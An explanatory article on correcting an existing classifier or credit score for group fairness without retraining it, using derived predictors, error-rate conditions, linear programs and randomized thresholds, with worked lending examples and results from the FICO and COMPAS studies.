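# Correcting an existing predictor for fairness without retraining: derived predictors and what they need at runtime

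## Scores, groups and error rates

A derived predictor is a decision rule that combines an existing model's output with a person's membership of a group, such as a race or a sex, to make new decisions that meet a chosen fairness condition. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It suits organisations that rely on a model somebody else built, because it corrects the model's output and so requires neither the model's inputs nor the means to retrain it.

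A lender that buys credit scores pays a company for one number per applicant and has no say over the formula or the data behind it. One example is the FICO score, which lenders across the United States use and which runs from 300 to 850. We call this number the *score*, R. A higher R means the model estimates that repayment is more likely.

The lender wants to know the *outcome*, Y, which equals 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if the applicant defaults. Hardt and colleagues studied a sample of 301,536 scores from 2003 and counted a person as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months. This definition is broad. At a score of 620, 18% of people default on at least one account, while the chance of default on an individual new loan is only about 2%. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook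 on fairness, add that it is unclear which outcome the score's makers trained it to predict, because the model is proprietary.

The lender turns a score into a decision by picking a *threshold* t and approving everyone who scores above it. This gives a yes-or-no prediction Ŷ, which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The right threshold depends on how much the lender earns from a good loan and loses on a bad one. If a good loan earns 18 units and a bad one loses 82, lending to someone who repays with probability p earns 18p − 82(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p exceeds 0.82. In the FICO data, a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, corresponds to an 82% non-default rate.

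The lender has to be fair across the groups defined by the *sensitive attribute*, A. United States law protects race, sex, religion and disability, among other categories. In the FICO data, A is race, with four values: Asian, Hispanic, black and white non-Hispanic. If two attributes matter, A can take one value for each combination of their values.

### Errors in two groups

Take 200 invented applicants, 100 from each of two groups, *a* and *b*, and one cutoff of 620 for everybody.

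| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay (Y = 1) | 80 | 60 |
| Repayers the lender approves | 60 | 30 |
| Applicants who would default (Y = 0) | 20 | 40 |
| Defaulters the lender approves | 5 | 4 |
| True positive rate | 60/80 = 75% | 30/60 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 5/20 = 25% | 4/40 = 10% |
| Share of the group approved | 65% | 34% |

The *true positive rate* is the share of repayers who get a loan, and the *false positive rate* is the share of defaulters who get one. "Positive" here means the good outcome (repayment). Many sources on credit and crime use it for the bad outcome (default, reoffending), which swaps false positives and false negatives.

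Everyone in the table faces the same cutoff, but three quarters of repayers in group *a* get a loan, compared with only half in group *b*. Hardt and colleagues found the same pattern in the FICO data. Under a single cutoff, among people who would not default, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people.

Moving the threshold changes both rates together. If the lender lowers the threshold for group *b* to 580, it might approve 45 of the 60 repayers and 12 of the 40 defaulters, raising the true positive rate from 50% to 75% and the false positive rate from 10% to 30%. Plotting the two rates for every threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, gives the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nobody gets a loan, to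 the top right, where everybody does. If the score has no bearing on repayment, the curve is a straight diagonal between those corners. The better the score separates repayers from defaulters, the further the curve bends towards the top left, where every repayer gets a loan and no defaulter does.

Each group has its own ROC curve. In the FICO data, the curve for white borrowers lies above those for the other groups, which means that the score predicts repayment more accurately among white borrowers. The curves don't show how often each group repays, so a group could have the highest repayment rate and still have the lowest curve.

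### Four fairness conditions

*Demographic parity* requires the lender to approve the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The lender can reach that share by any method, even by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, but it cannot have any gap in approval rates, even one that matches a real gap in repayment. The lender in the table violates demographic parity because it approves 65% of group *a* and 34% of group *b*. It could comply by lowering group *b*'s cutoff until 65 of that group's 100 members had loans.

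*Equal opportunity* requires the lender to approve people who would repay at the same rate in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). The groups may still differ in their overall approval rates and in how often the lender approves defaulters. Cutoffs of 620 for group *a* and 580 for group *b* meet this requirement because the true positive rate is 75% in both groups.

*Equalized odds* also requires equal approval rates among defaulters, so both the true and the false positive rates must match across groups. Overall approval rates can still differ to the extent that repayment rates do. The 620 and 580 cutoffs fail this test because 25% of defaulters in group *a* get loans, compared with 30% in group *b*.

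A score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 is *calibrated* if, among people with a score of p, a share p repay. *Within-group calibration* requires this in every group separately, so a score of 0.8 cannot mean 80% repayment in one group and 70% in another. Approval rates and error rates can still differ between groups. When groups repay at different rates, an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both within-group calibration and equalized odds.

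If the lender could foresee every outcome, so that Ŷ = Y, it would approve all 80 repayers in group *a*, all 60 in group *b* and nobody else. Both groups would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, which satisfies equalized odds and therefore equal opportunity. Demographic parity would fail, because the lender would approve 80% of group *a* but only 60% of group *b*. To achieve parity, it would have to reject 20 people in group *a* who would have repaid, lend to 20 in group *b* who would default, or do some of each. This conflict arises whenever the groups repay at different rates.

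Hardt and colleagues based their case for their two conditions largely on this point. A condition that rules out perfect prediction conflicts with the purpose of building a predictor, whereas equalized odds becomes easier to meet as the predictor improves. The argument is good to the extent that Y can be trusted. If the recorded outcome is the product of past unfairness, a perfect predictor of it carries that unfairness forward and still meets both conditions.

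### Leaving the sensitive attribute out

Keeping A out of the model, known as *fairness through unawareness*, often fails to remedy unequal treatment because one can work out A from other features, called *redundant encodings*.

Barocas and colleagues note that visits to pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. That correlation was much too small to identify anyone's gender, but a browsing history contains many similar ones, and together they predict gender far more accurately. So if gender helps to predict the outcome, a model trained on browsing histories without the gender column can learn practically the same function as one trained with it.

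It is also not always possible to find and remove the encoding. The textbook's example is a hypothetical company that predicts income from DNA. Genes reflect ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in some countries, so a model could use this correlation even if nobody included ancestry as an input. Deleting a few genetic markers would not help, because traces of ancestry run through the whole genome.

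If loan officers used to mark down one group, a model trained on their decisions will also mark it down, through features correlated with group membership. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018) describe this effect in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* and call it indirect discrimination, or redlining.

A small set of hand-picked features may not encode A well, but dropping A can still do harm. For example, doctors sometimes have legitimate reasons to let a choice of medication vary with race, when race correlates with an underlying cause. Patients may get the wrong drug under a rule that requires the choice to be independent of race.

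The lender's single cutoff also ignores group membership, yet the table shows a gap between the groups, 75% versus 50%. To close it, the lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to and use that information in its decisions.

### Data, training or outputs

There are three places to act, and they differ in what they require of the person acting.

*Preprocessing* changes the data before training. One technique gives extra weight to records that are rarer than they should be, such as members of a disadvantaged group with a good outcome. Another switches the labels of borderline cases, and a third transforms the features so that they no longer carry information about A. The modified data can be used to train any kind of model. These techniques all require access to the training records and retraining.

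*In-processing* changes the training procedure, for instance by adding an unfairness penalty to the quantity being minimised. Because training then optimises for accuracy and fairness together, Barocas and colleagues say this approach could produce the most useful predictions. It requires access to both the raw data and the training pipeline, and a method designed for one class of model often does not work for another.

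*Post-processing* changes a finished model's outputs without changing the data or training. Derived predictors are a form of post-processing. The method requires the model's outputs and each person's group, and for conditions on error rates it also requires past outcomes to compute the correction. It does not require access to the model's inner workings. The usual objection is that the correction openly uses group membership by applying different cutoffs to different groups.

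There is a practical argument for post-processing even where retraining is possible. Methods that act earlier have to be applied again each time someone raises a concern about a different attribute. Kamiran and colleagues had worked with the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry and with the national statistics office, where age, gender and race all mattered. They thought this repeated work was one reason practitioners had been slow to adopt the existing methods.

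Researchers have mostly worked on the other two approaches. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications and found 212 that used in-processing, 123 that used preprocessing and 56 that used post-processing, with some using more than one. The lender with the bought-in score can use only post-processing, because it can change only the model's outputs.

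### Adjusting outputs before 2016

Correcting a score by group is older than machine learning. In 1971 the psychologist Robert Thorndike, writing about test fairness, proposed that the share of each group that passes should equal the share that would succeed, and that testers should set a separate cutoff for each group to achieve this. Under Thorndike's rule, the lender in the table would approve 80 people in group *a* and 60 in group *b*.

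Computer scientists began working on the problem around 2009. The early methods that Hort and colleagues list include one by Pedreschi and co-authors (2009), which lowered the confidence attached to discriminatory rules in a rule-based model, and one by Kamiran and co-authors (2010), which relabelled the leaves of a decision tree. Both require access to the model's internals, which a buyer of scores does not have.

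*Reject option classification*, which Kamiran and co-authors first presented in 2012, requires only a score and the person's group. It assumes that a biased decision maker forms an impression of a candidate's merit, then adjusts it up or down according to group. The adjustment makes no difference to very strong or very weak candidates, so the decisions it changes lie close to the cutoff. The method therefore overrides the model for anyone whose estimated probability of the good outcome is within some margin η of 0.5, giving members of the disadvantaged group the favourable decision and members of the advantaged group the unfavourable one. With η at 0.1, a disadvantaged applicant with a score of 0.43 is approved, and an advantaged applicant with a score of 0.57 is refused. In the 2018 version, Kamiran and colleagues judge the result by the remaining gap in approval rates, either the whole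 gap or the part that legitimate factors do not explain, and do not consider error rates within each group.

Those error rates became a public issue in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's charge of racial bias rested in effect on unequal false positive rates. The tool's maker, Northpointe, answered that its scores were calibrated within each group. The paper by Hardt and colleagues is dated October of that year, when group-specific cutoffs were already 45 years old. It set equal error rates as the target and showed how to use records of people's scores, groups and actual outcomes to compute the correction that reaches the target with the fewest wrong decisions.

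## What a derived predictor is and how to build one from yes-or-no predictions

Hardt and colleagues define a derived predictor Ỹ as "a possibly randomized function of the random variables (R, A) alone", where R is the score and A is the group. Two applicants with the same score and group must therefore have the same chance of approval, whatever else differs between them. Formally, Ỹ is independent of the features X given R and A. The definition also works with a yes-or-no prediction Ŷ in place of the score.

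Past outcomes help to choose the rule, but the finished rule cannot use Y, because it has to work for a new person whose outcome nobody knows yet. In the lecture notes *Algorithmic fairness*, Chen (2021) states this as a second condition, that the corrected decision Ỹ is independent of Y given Ŷ and A. Most of the calculation below depends on this condition.

### Which rules qualify

Cutoffs of 620 for group *a* and 580 for group *b* make a derived predictor. So does a single cutoff for everybody, since a function of R and A doesn't have to depend on A. Refusing everybody also counts. A derived predictor can be random, for example by tossing a coin for each person in group *b* who scores between 580 and 600. Thorndike's separate pass marks and reject option classification are older than the term, but both qualify because each uses only a score and a group.

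A rule that uses income in addition to the score is not a derived predictor, even though income probably went into the score already. Suppose the lender approves people in group *b* who score between 580 and 620 only if they earn more than $40,000. Two members of that group with a score of 600 can then get different decisions because of their incomes.

Some methods that researchers call post-processing fall outside the definition for this reason. One is LinearPost (Xian and Zhao, 2024, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*), which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities with or without knowledge of A. Without A, a second model has to estimate each person's group from the features, so whoever runs the correction needs the features too. With A, the version for demographic parity needs only the original model's probabilities and the recorded group, so it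 is a derived predictor.

### Four probabilities

A second invented lender buys a yes-or-no prediction for each applicant instead of a score. It has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, again called *a* and *b*, and half of each group would repay.

| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers with a "yes" (of 500) | 300 | 350 |
| Defaulters with a "yes" (of 500) | 100 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.1 |
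| True positive rate | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Wrong decisions | 300 | 200 |

A derived predictor's only inputs are Ŷ and A, which divide applicants into four kinds: "yes" in group *a*, "no" in group *a*, "yes" in group *b* and "no" in group *b*. It assigns everyone of the same kind the same chance of a final "yes", so four numbers between 0 and 1 fully describe any derived predictor.

For a group *g*, let k(g) be the chance that the correction keeps a "yes", and u(g) the chance that it upgrades a "no" to a "yes":

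k(g) = P(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = g)

u(g) = P(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = g)

Leaving a group alone means k = 1 and u = 0. The new error rates follow from the old ones. Write f for the group's original false positive rate and t for its true positive rate. Among defaulters, a share f started with a "yes" and keep it with probability k, while the other 1 − f started with a "no" and gain a "yes" with probability u. The same reasoning applies to repayers, which gives

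new false positive rate = f·k + (1 − f)·u

new true positive rate = t·k + (1 − t)·u

### The error rates within reach

A yes-or-no prediction gives each group a single point (false positive rate, true positive rate) on the axes of an ROC curve. The point is (0.2, 0.6) for group *a* and (0.1, 0.7) for group *b*.

Four simple rules set the limits on where a correction can move that point. Refusing everybody (k = 0, u = 0) puts the group at (0, 0), and approving everybody (k = 1, u = 1) puts it at (1, 1). Leaving the predictions alone leaves the group where it is. Reversing every prediction (k = 0, u = 1) reflects the group's point through the centre of the plot, to (0.8, 0.4) for group *a* and (0.9, 0.3) for group *b*.

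These four points are the corners of a parallelogram. Any other choice of k and u is a weighted mixture of the four rules, so its point lies inside the parallelogram or on its edge. This region is called the *convex hull* of the four points. Hardt and colleagues proved that derived predictors can reach every point in it and none outside it.

Chen adds that each reachable point corresponds to exactly one pair of values for k and u, because the two formulas above are linear equations in two unknowns. This does not hold when the predictor's true and false positive rates are equal. Its predictions then carry no information about repayment within the group, and the parallelogram collapses onto the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

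A correction cannot widen the gap between the true and false positive rates of a predictor that is better than guessing. Subtracting the formula for the new false positive rate from the one for the new true positive rate gives a gap of (k − u)(t − f), and k − u is never more than 1. Group *a* starts with a gap of 0.4 and group *b* with 0.6, so no derived predictor can give group *a* the original rates of group *b*.

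### The linear program

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must therefore lie in both parallelograms. In the example, group *a*'s parallelogram lies inside group *b*'s, so the lender can use any point in it and wants the cheapest one.

Hardt and colleagues showed that finding it is a *linear program*: the task of minimising a weighted sum of unknowns when the constraints are also weighted sums. Ordinary software solves such problems quickly. If the lender wants as few wrong decisions as possible, the program is to minimise

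1,000 − 200·k(a) + 200·u(a) − 300·k(b) + 300·u(b)

subject to

0.2·k(a) + 0.8·u(a) = 0.1·k(b) + 0.9·u(b)

0.6·k(a) + 0.4·u(a) = 0.7·k(b) + 0.3·u(b)

with all four unknowns between 0 and 1. The first equation makes the false positive rates equal and the second does the same for the true positive rates.

The *objective*, the quantity to minimise, is the number of errors. With all four unknowns at zero, the lender refuses everybody, which is wrong for the 1,000 people who would repay. Raising u(b) from 0 to 1 approves the 600 people in group *b* who had a "no". Of these, 450 would default and 150 would repay, so the change adds 450 errors and removes 150. The net increase of 300 is the coefficient on u(b). *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) gives the general program in this form, using shares of all applicants instead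 of counts. The coefficient on each unknown is the share who have the corresponding group and prediction and Y = 0, minus the share who have the same group and prediction and Y = 1.

The objective is linear for two reasons. First, each applicant is of exactly one kind, so only one of the four unknowns affects that person's decision, and the unknowns are never multiplied together. Second, the rule doesn't use Y, so the expected numbers of repayers and defaulters it upgrades within a kind are both proportional to that kind's unknown. For example, if u(b) is 0.5, the rule upgrades half of each on average. Weighting the two types of error differently changes the coefficients, but the objective stays linear.

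The problem can become considerably more elaborate and still be a linear program. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) replaces the error rates with an arbitrary measure of how happy each person is with a decision, and each group's average happiness is still linear in the correction's probabilities. A lender could also take the size of the loan into account and still have a linear program.

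Under some fairness conditions, the problem is no longer a linear program. *Predictive parity*, for example, requires the share of approved applicants who repay to be the same in each group. Chen shows that this share is a ratio with the unknown probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator. Setting two such ratios equal produces products of unknowns, which a linear program can't include.

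### Equalized odds in the example

The solution leaves group *a* alone and moves group *b* to group *a*'s rates. That requires

0.1·k(b) + 0.9·u(b) = 0.2

0.7·k(b) + 0.3·u(b) = 0.6

which gives k(b) = 4/5 and u(b) = 2/15. Of the 400 people in group *b* who had a "yes", 320 keep it on average, 280 of them repayers and 40 defaulters. Of the 600 who had a "no", 80 gain a "yes", 20 of them repayers and 60 defaulters. The lender now approves 300 repayers and 100 defaulters in group *b*, exactly as in group *a*. Wrong decisions in group *b* rise from 200 to 300, and those in group *a* stay at 300 (the obvious objection being that group *b* is worse off and group *a* no better off).

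No correction that gives both groups the same rates makes fewer errors. Because half of each group would repay, the number of wrong decisions in a group is 500 × (1 − the difference between its two rates). Group *a*'s difference cannot exceed 0.4, so any point that both groups share produces at least 300 errors in each.

Awasthi and colleagues point out that there can be more than one best correction. When half of all applicants have Y = 1, adding the same constant to all four probabilities doesn't change the total number of errors, and the result is just as good as long as every probability stays between 0 and 1. No such shift is possible here because group *a*'s probabilities are already at 1 and 0.

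The example also shows an error in Hardt and colleagues' proof that the objective is linear. They treat the event that Ỹ agrees with Ŷ as independent of the prediction and the outcome. In this example, that assumption would put the share of applicants who both repay and get a loan at 31.3%, but the true share is 30%. Their result is still correct, and Chen proves it without the assumption by splitting people by group and original prediction.

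The best derived predictor depends heavily on costs. Suppose a good loan earns 18 units and a bad one loses 82, as for the lender with the 620 cutoff. At group *a*'s rates, the second lender would lose 2,800 units in each group (18 × 300 − 82 × 100 = −2,800). No other shared point makes a profit either, so the best derived predictor that satisfies equalized odds refuses everybody. Before the correction, the loans to group *b* earned 2,200.

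The lender also has to use chance when it runs the rule. Awasthi and colleagues describe this as tossing a biased coin for each new person. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, warn that giving everybody the more likely decision instead loses the guarantee and can return the original predictions. That would happen here, because a 4/5 chance rounds to "yes" and a 2/15 chance rounds to "no", so nothing would change for anyone in group *b*.

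### Equal opportunity in the example

Equal opportunity drops the equation for false positive rates and keeps the one for true positive rates. The solution again leaves group *a*'s predictions unchanged. In group *b* it keeps each "yes" with probability 6/7 and never changes a "no" to a "yes", which lowers the true positive rate from 0.7 to 0.6.

| | Original predictions | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity |
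|---|---|---|---|
| Group *b*: chance of keeping a "yes" | 1 | 4/5 | 6/7 |
| Group *b*: chance of upgrading a "no" | 0 | 2/15 | 0 |
| Group *b*: false positive rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.086 |
| Group *b*: true positive rate | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong decisions in group *b* | 200 | 300 | about 243 |
| Wrong decisions in group *a* | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The weaker condition saves about 57 errors because the lender no longer has to approve extra defaulters in group *b* to match group *a*.

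There is another way to meet it, which is to raise group *a* instead. Upgrading a quarter of group *a*'s "no" predictions would bring its true positive rate to 0.7 and leave group *b* untouched. Group *a* would then have 350 wrong decisions and group *b* 200, a total of 550 compared with 543. So the program takes loans away from repayers in group *b*, rather than giving more to repayers in group *a*, for the sake of seven errors in 2,000 decisions. If refusing a repayer cost just 8% more than approving a defaulter, the answer would flip. Anyone who uses the method should probably check how close the runner-up is, since the two corrections treat people very differently. (A full score, with a whole ROC curve for each group, leaves more options than a single yes or no.)

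### More groups and more classes

Hardt and colleagues note that the same proof works for more than two groups. Each extra group adds two probabilities and, for equalized odds, two equations. The shared point must lie in every group's parallelogram, so adding a group can shrink the set of possible corrections but never enlarge it. In simulations by Putzel and Lee, the correction lowered accuracy by about 8% in a reference case with two groups and about 13% with three, although the margins of error overlap.

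Many predictions have more than two possible values. Morgan and Pass (2018), in *Achieving Fair Treatment in Algorithmic Classification*, extended the method to any finite set of outcomes and groups. Each group gets a table that gives, for each pair of values *i* and *j*, the probability that an original prediction of *i* becomes a final prediction of *j*. The objective and constraints are still linear in these probabilities. *Post-Fair Federated Learning* (2024) uses the same construction for a model that several communities train together, and lets each probability depend on a person's community as well as their group.

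With more classes, there is also more than one way to define equal treatment. Putzel and Lee's strictest definition requires every type of mistake to be equally common in each group. Their example is predicting whether someone will reoffend within one year, two years, three years or never. Predicting three years for someone who reoffends within one is a much worse mistake than predicting three for someone who reoffends within two, so groups with equal overall error rates could still differ in how serious their errors are. A looser definition equalizes only how often each class is correctly identified and how often it is wrongly predicted. Their multiclass equal opportunity equalizes only the correct identifications. That may be enough when every outcome is good, as when a college decides whether an admitted student also gets a scholarship or a place in an honours programme.

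The constraints also become harder to satisfy together when there are more than two classes. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the yes-or-no case, where fairness only requires matching single rates, with the multiclass case, where the constraints are coupled. A person's class probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. The paper's post-processing method is not a derived predictor, because it works without A and uses a second model to estimate group membership from the features.

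The main practical difficulty is the amount of data. With C classes and G groups, the tables hold C × C × G probabilities. Two classes and two groups give eight probabilities, but only four are free because the chances of "yes" and "no" add up to 1. Five classes and two groups give 50.

Morgan and Pass tried the method on the COMPAS risk scores, which run from 1 to 10, using records of 5,278 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. For each group and original score, the correction needs a probability for each of the ten possible new scores, or 200 probabilities in all. Requiring exact equality of treatment reduced accuracy only slightly, from 65.9% to 64.4%. They also looked for the fair correction that stayed closest to the original scores. It left most black defendants' scores unchanged and raised many white defendants' scores by one to three points, but it also moved 26%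 of black defendants with a score of 8 down to a score of 1. They attributed such anomalies to the small dataset.

They nevertheless argued that their results hold for COMPAS scores in general, which seems too strong a claim. They measured fairness on the same records they used to compute the correction, and with 5,278 records the error bound in their theorem is too loose to guarantee anything. Under that bound, if the smallest group's share of the population halves, the same guarantee requires four times as many records.

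Putzel and Lee tested for this problem on four datasets, each with two groups. When they computed the correction and measured it on the same records, the gap between the groups fell to zero every time. They then computed it on 80% of the records and applied it to the other 20%, repeating this with different splits until every record had been in the 20%. In the table, the gap is the average difference between the two groups' rates across all combinations of true and predicted class.

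| Dataset | Records | Probabilities | Accuracy on new data, before and after | Gap on new data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 22,406 | 18 | 88% → 83% | 0.11 → 0.01 |
| Parkinson's severity | 5,875 | 18 | 93% → 82% | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 18 | 74% → 61% | 0.07 → 0.16 |
| Obesity level | 1,490 | 50 | 78% → 41% | 0.05 → 0.07 |

The correction made predictions fairer only on the largest dataset. On the other three, it made them less accurate and less fair, and for cannabis use the gap more than doubled. Putzel and Lee concluded that the method is unlikely to work on small datasets with many combinations of class and group, but they did not determine how many records are enough.

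Four datasets are too few to establish that number. The bar exam data also had the widest initial gap to correct. Sampling error may not explain everything, since each set of 18 probabilities in the Parkinson's data was estimated from about 4,700 records, yet accuracy fell by 11 points on new data compared with 2 on the fitting data. Sampling error is less of a problem in the yes-or-no case, which has far fewer numbers to estimate. Hardt and colleagues ignored it there, reasoning that eight parameters describe the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome, and that samples give very accurate estimates of these when groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced.

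## Building a derived predictor from a score

A score allows better corrections than a yes-or-no prediction because it also ranks the people on each side of the cutoff. Suppose a third invented lender has a score from 0 to 1. In group *b*, a cutoff of 0.7 gives a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.5, and a cutoff of 0.5 raises these rates to 0.3 and 0.8. If the lender can accept a false positive rate of 0.3 in this group, it can lower the cutoff to 0.5 and approve 80% of the group's repayers.

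Now suppose the lender has only the yes-or-no predictions that the 0.7 cutoff produces. Scores of 0.69 and 0.05 both appear as "no". The lender can raise the false positive rate to 0.3 only by changing two ninths of the "no" predictions to "yes" at random. That brings the true positive rate to 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/9, or about 0.61. For the same number of bad loans, the lender approves about 19 fewer of every hundred repayers than it would with the score.

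### Equal opportunity with fixed cutoffs

Equal opportunity requires only that the groups have equal true positive rates, and the lender can adjust one cutoff for each group. As the lender lowers a group's cutoff from the top of the scale to the bottom, its true positive rate rises from 0 to 1. If the rate rises without jumps, it takes every value in between, so each group has a cutoff that gives the lender's target rate. Suppose the target is 0.65. Group *a* might reach it with a cutoff of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and group *b* with a cutoff of 0.63 and a false positive rate of 0.17. Equal opportunity allows the false positive rates to differ.

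A fixed cutoff also approves the fewest defaulters for the target true positive rate, as long as people with higher scores are more likely to repay. Any other rule with the same true positive rate would reject some high scorers in favour of lower ones, and so approve more defaulters. If higher scorers repay less often over part of the scale, the ROC curve bends inward there, and choosing randomly between two cutoffs can approve fewer defaulters than a single cutoff with the same true positive rate.

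The lender still has to choose the target rate. Hardt and colleagues showed that the total cost is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of this rate, so ternary search can find its lowest point. The lender computes the cost at two targets, one third and two thirds of the way along the range, drops the third of the range between the higher-cost target and the nearest end, and repeats. Twenty rounds narrow the range from a width of 1 to about 0.0003.

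All this assumes a score with many possible values. COMPAS risk scores have only ten, so the true positive rate jumps as the cutoff moves, and the rates of two groups will rarely match exactly. Whoever applies the correction then has to randomize decisions for people who score exactly at the cutoff. A yes-or-no prediction has only two values, which is why the second lender had to keep each "yes" in group *b* with probability 6/7 even for equal opportunity.

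*One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) later applied group-specific cutoffs of this kind to machine learning predictions of consumer default, grouping people by the income level of their area. The cutoffs significantly narrowed the gap in true positive rates for lower-income areas.

### Equalized odds and the lowest curve

Equalized odds adds a second condition, but each group still has only one cutoff to adjust. Changing the cutoff moves the group along its own ROC curve, so two groups can have the same pair of rates only where their curves meet. All curves meet at the two ends, where the lender refuses everybody or approves everybody. Two curves may also cross in between. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) points out that with three or more groups, the curves are highly unlikely to all cross at the same place.

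Small and colleagues treat the point nearest the top left corner where two groups' ROC curves cross as the best solution. Hardt and colleagues are more cautious because a crossing can be a poor trade-off. Their caution seems right, since if the only crossing is at a false positive rate of 0.6, using it means approving 60% of defaulters.

Fixed cutoffs achieve equalized odds everywhere in one case, when the two groups' curves coincide. This happens, for example, if a score is equally accurate in both groups except that everyone in group *a* gets 40 extra points. The same point on the curves might then correspond to a cutoff of 660 in group *a* and 620 in the other group. Setting the cutoffs 40 points apart removes the bias without randomization.

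Otherwise the lender has to randomize. By choosing at random between two cutoffs for each applicant in a group, it can put the group anywhere on the straight line between the corresponding points on that group's curve. It can therefore reach every point in the curve's convex hull, which is the region between the diagonal and the curve, with any dents bridged by straight lines. It can also reach points below the diagonal, but those are worse than guessing. Equalized odds requires every group to be at the same point, so the candidates are the points where all the hulls overlap.

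The table shows how to find the upper edge of this overlap for the third lender.

| False positive rate | True positive rate, group *a* | True positive rate, group *b* | Best rate both can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate both groups can reach is the lower of the two groups' rates. The upper edge is therefore the pointwise minimum of the group curves, and it works as the ROC curve of the corrected predictor. The group that sets the limit can change with the false positive rate. Here it is group *a* at 0.1 and 0.2 but group *b* at 0.3.

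The best point on this edge depends on what mistakes cost. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, write the expected cost per applicant as

The lender's expected cost per applicant is (cost of a bad loan × share who default × false positive rate) + (cost of refusing a repayer × share who repay × (1 − true positive rate)).

The 2016 paper has the same formula without the two shares, which is harmless only if half of all applicants repay.

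### Randomized thresholds

Suppose the third lender's costs make (0.2, 0.65) the best common point. A fixed cutoff of 0.6 already gives group *a* these rates. Group *b*'s curve passes above the point, so no single cutoff gives group *b* the same rates. But the point lies halfway between (0.1, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.8), group *b*'s rates at cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.5. The lender therefore approves everyone in group *b* who scores above 0.7, refuses everyone below 0.5 and tosses a fair coin for each person in between.

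Among defaulters in group *b*, 10% score above 0.7 and another 20% score between the cutoffs. Half of that 20% get loans, so the false positive rate is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Among repayers, 50% score above 0.7 and 30% score between the cutoffs, so the true positive rate is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. If the chance of approval between the cutoffs is p instead of one half, the rates are

false positive rate = 0.1·(1 − p) + 0.3·p

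true positive rate = 0.5·(1 − p) + 0.8·p

This is a *randomized threshold*. Equivalently, the lender could choose each applicant's cutoff at random, either 0.7 or 0.5 with equal probability.

The coin toss necessarily makes the predictor worse for group *b*. A fixed cutoff of 0.6 would give group *b* (0.2, 0.7), with the same number of bad loans and five more good ones for every hundred repayers. The lender gives up those good loans because it cannot achieve the same rates for group *a*.

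Two cutoffs are always enough, because every point in a hull lies on a straight line between two points of the curve, but many such lines pass through the same point. In group *b*, the lender could instead use one cutoff of about 0.58, where the rates are 0.222 and 0.722, and approve a random 90% of the people above it. This also gives 0.2 and 0.65, but everyone above 0.58 faces a 10% risk of refusal, including people with nearly perfect scores. The first version randomizes the decision for 30% of repayers, and the second does so for 72%. In their own study, Hardt and colleagues randomized over the score range containing the fewest people, which seems a sensible default.

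### The FICO study

For that study they used data that the Federal Reserve had collected for a 2007 report to Congress. TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies, supplied a nationally representative sample of 301,536 anonymous credit records from June 2003 and updated them in December 2004. Federal Reserve staff added race and other personal details from the Social Security Administration and a commercial data company. Hardt and colleagues needed only summaries of these data: the number of people in each of the four racial groups, the distribution of scores in each group, and the share of people at each score who avoided default.

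Their lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, so approving someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing someone who would repay. They calculated the most profitable version of each of five rules.

| Rule | Cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, at the score where 82% of that group repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everybody, at the score where 82% of all people repay | 99.3% |
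| Equal opportunity | One per group, approving the same share of each group's repayers | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group, with chance in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group, approving the same share of each group | 69.8% |

The maximum-profit rule uses race, because the same score corresponds to somewhat different repayment rates in different groups. Ignoring race costs the lender only 0.7% of its profit. Black repayers are at a disadvantage under a single cutoff, and they still are under the maximum-profit rule. Demographic parity makes it easier for them to get a loan than for repayers of any other race. Within each race, the equal opportunity cutoff and the average equalized odds cutoff both lie between the maximum-profit and demographic parity cutoffs.

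Equal opportunity reduces profit by 7.2% from its maximum, equalized odds by 19.8%, and demographic parity by 30.2%.

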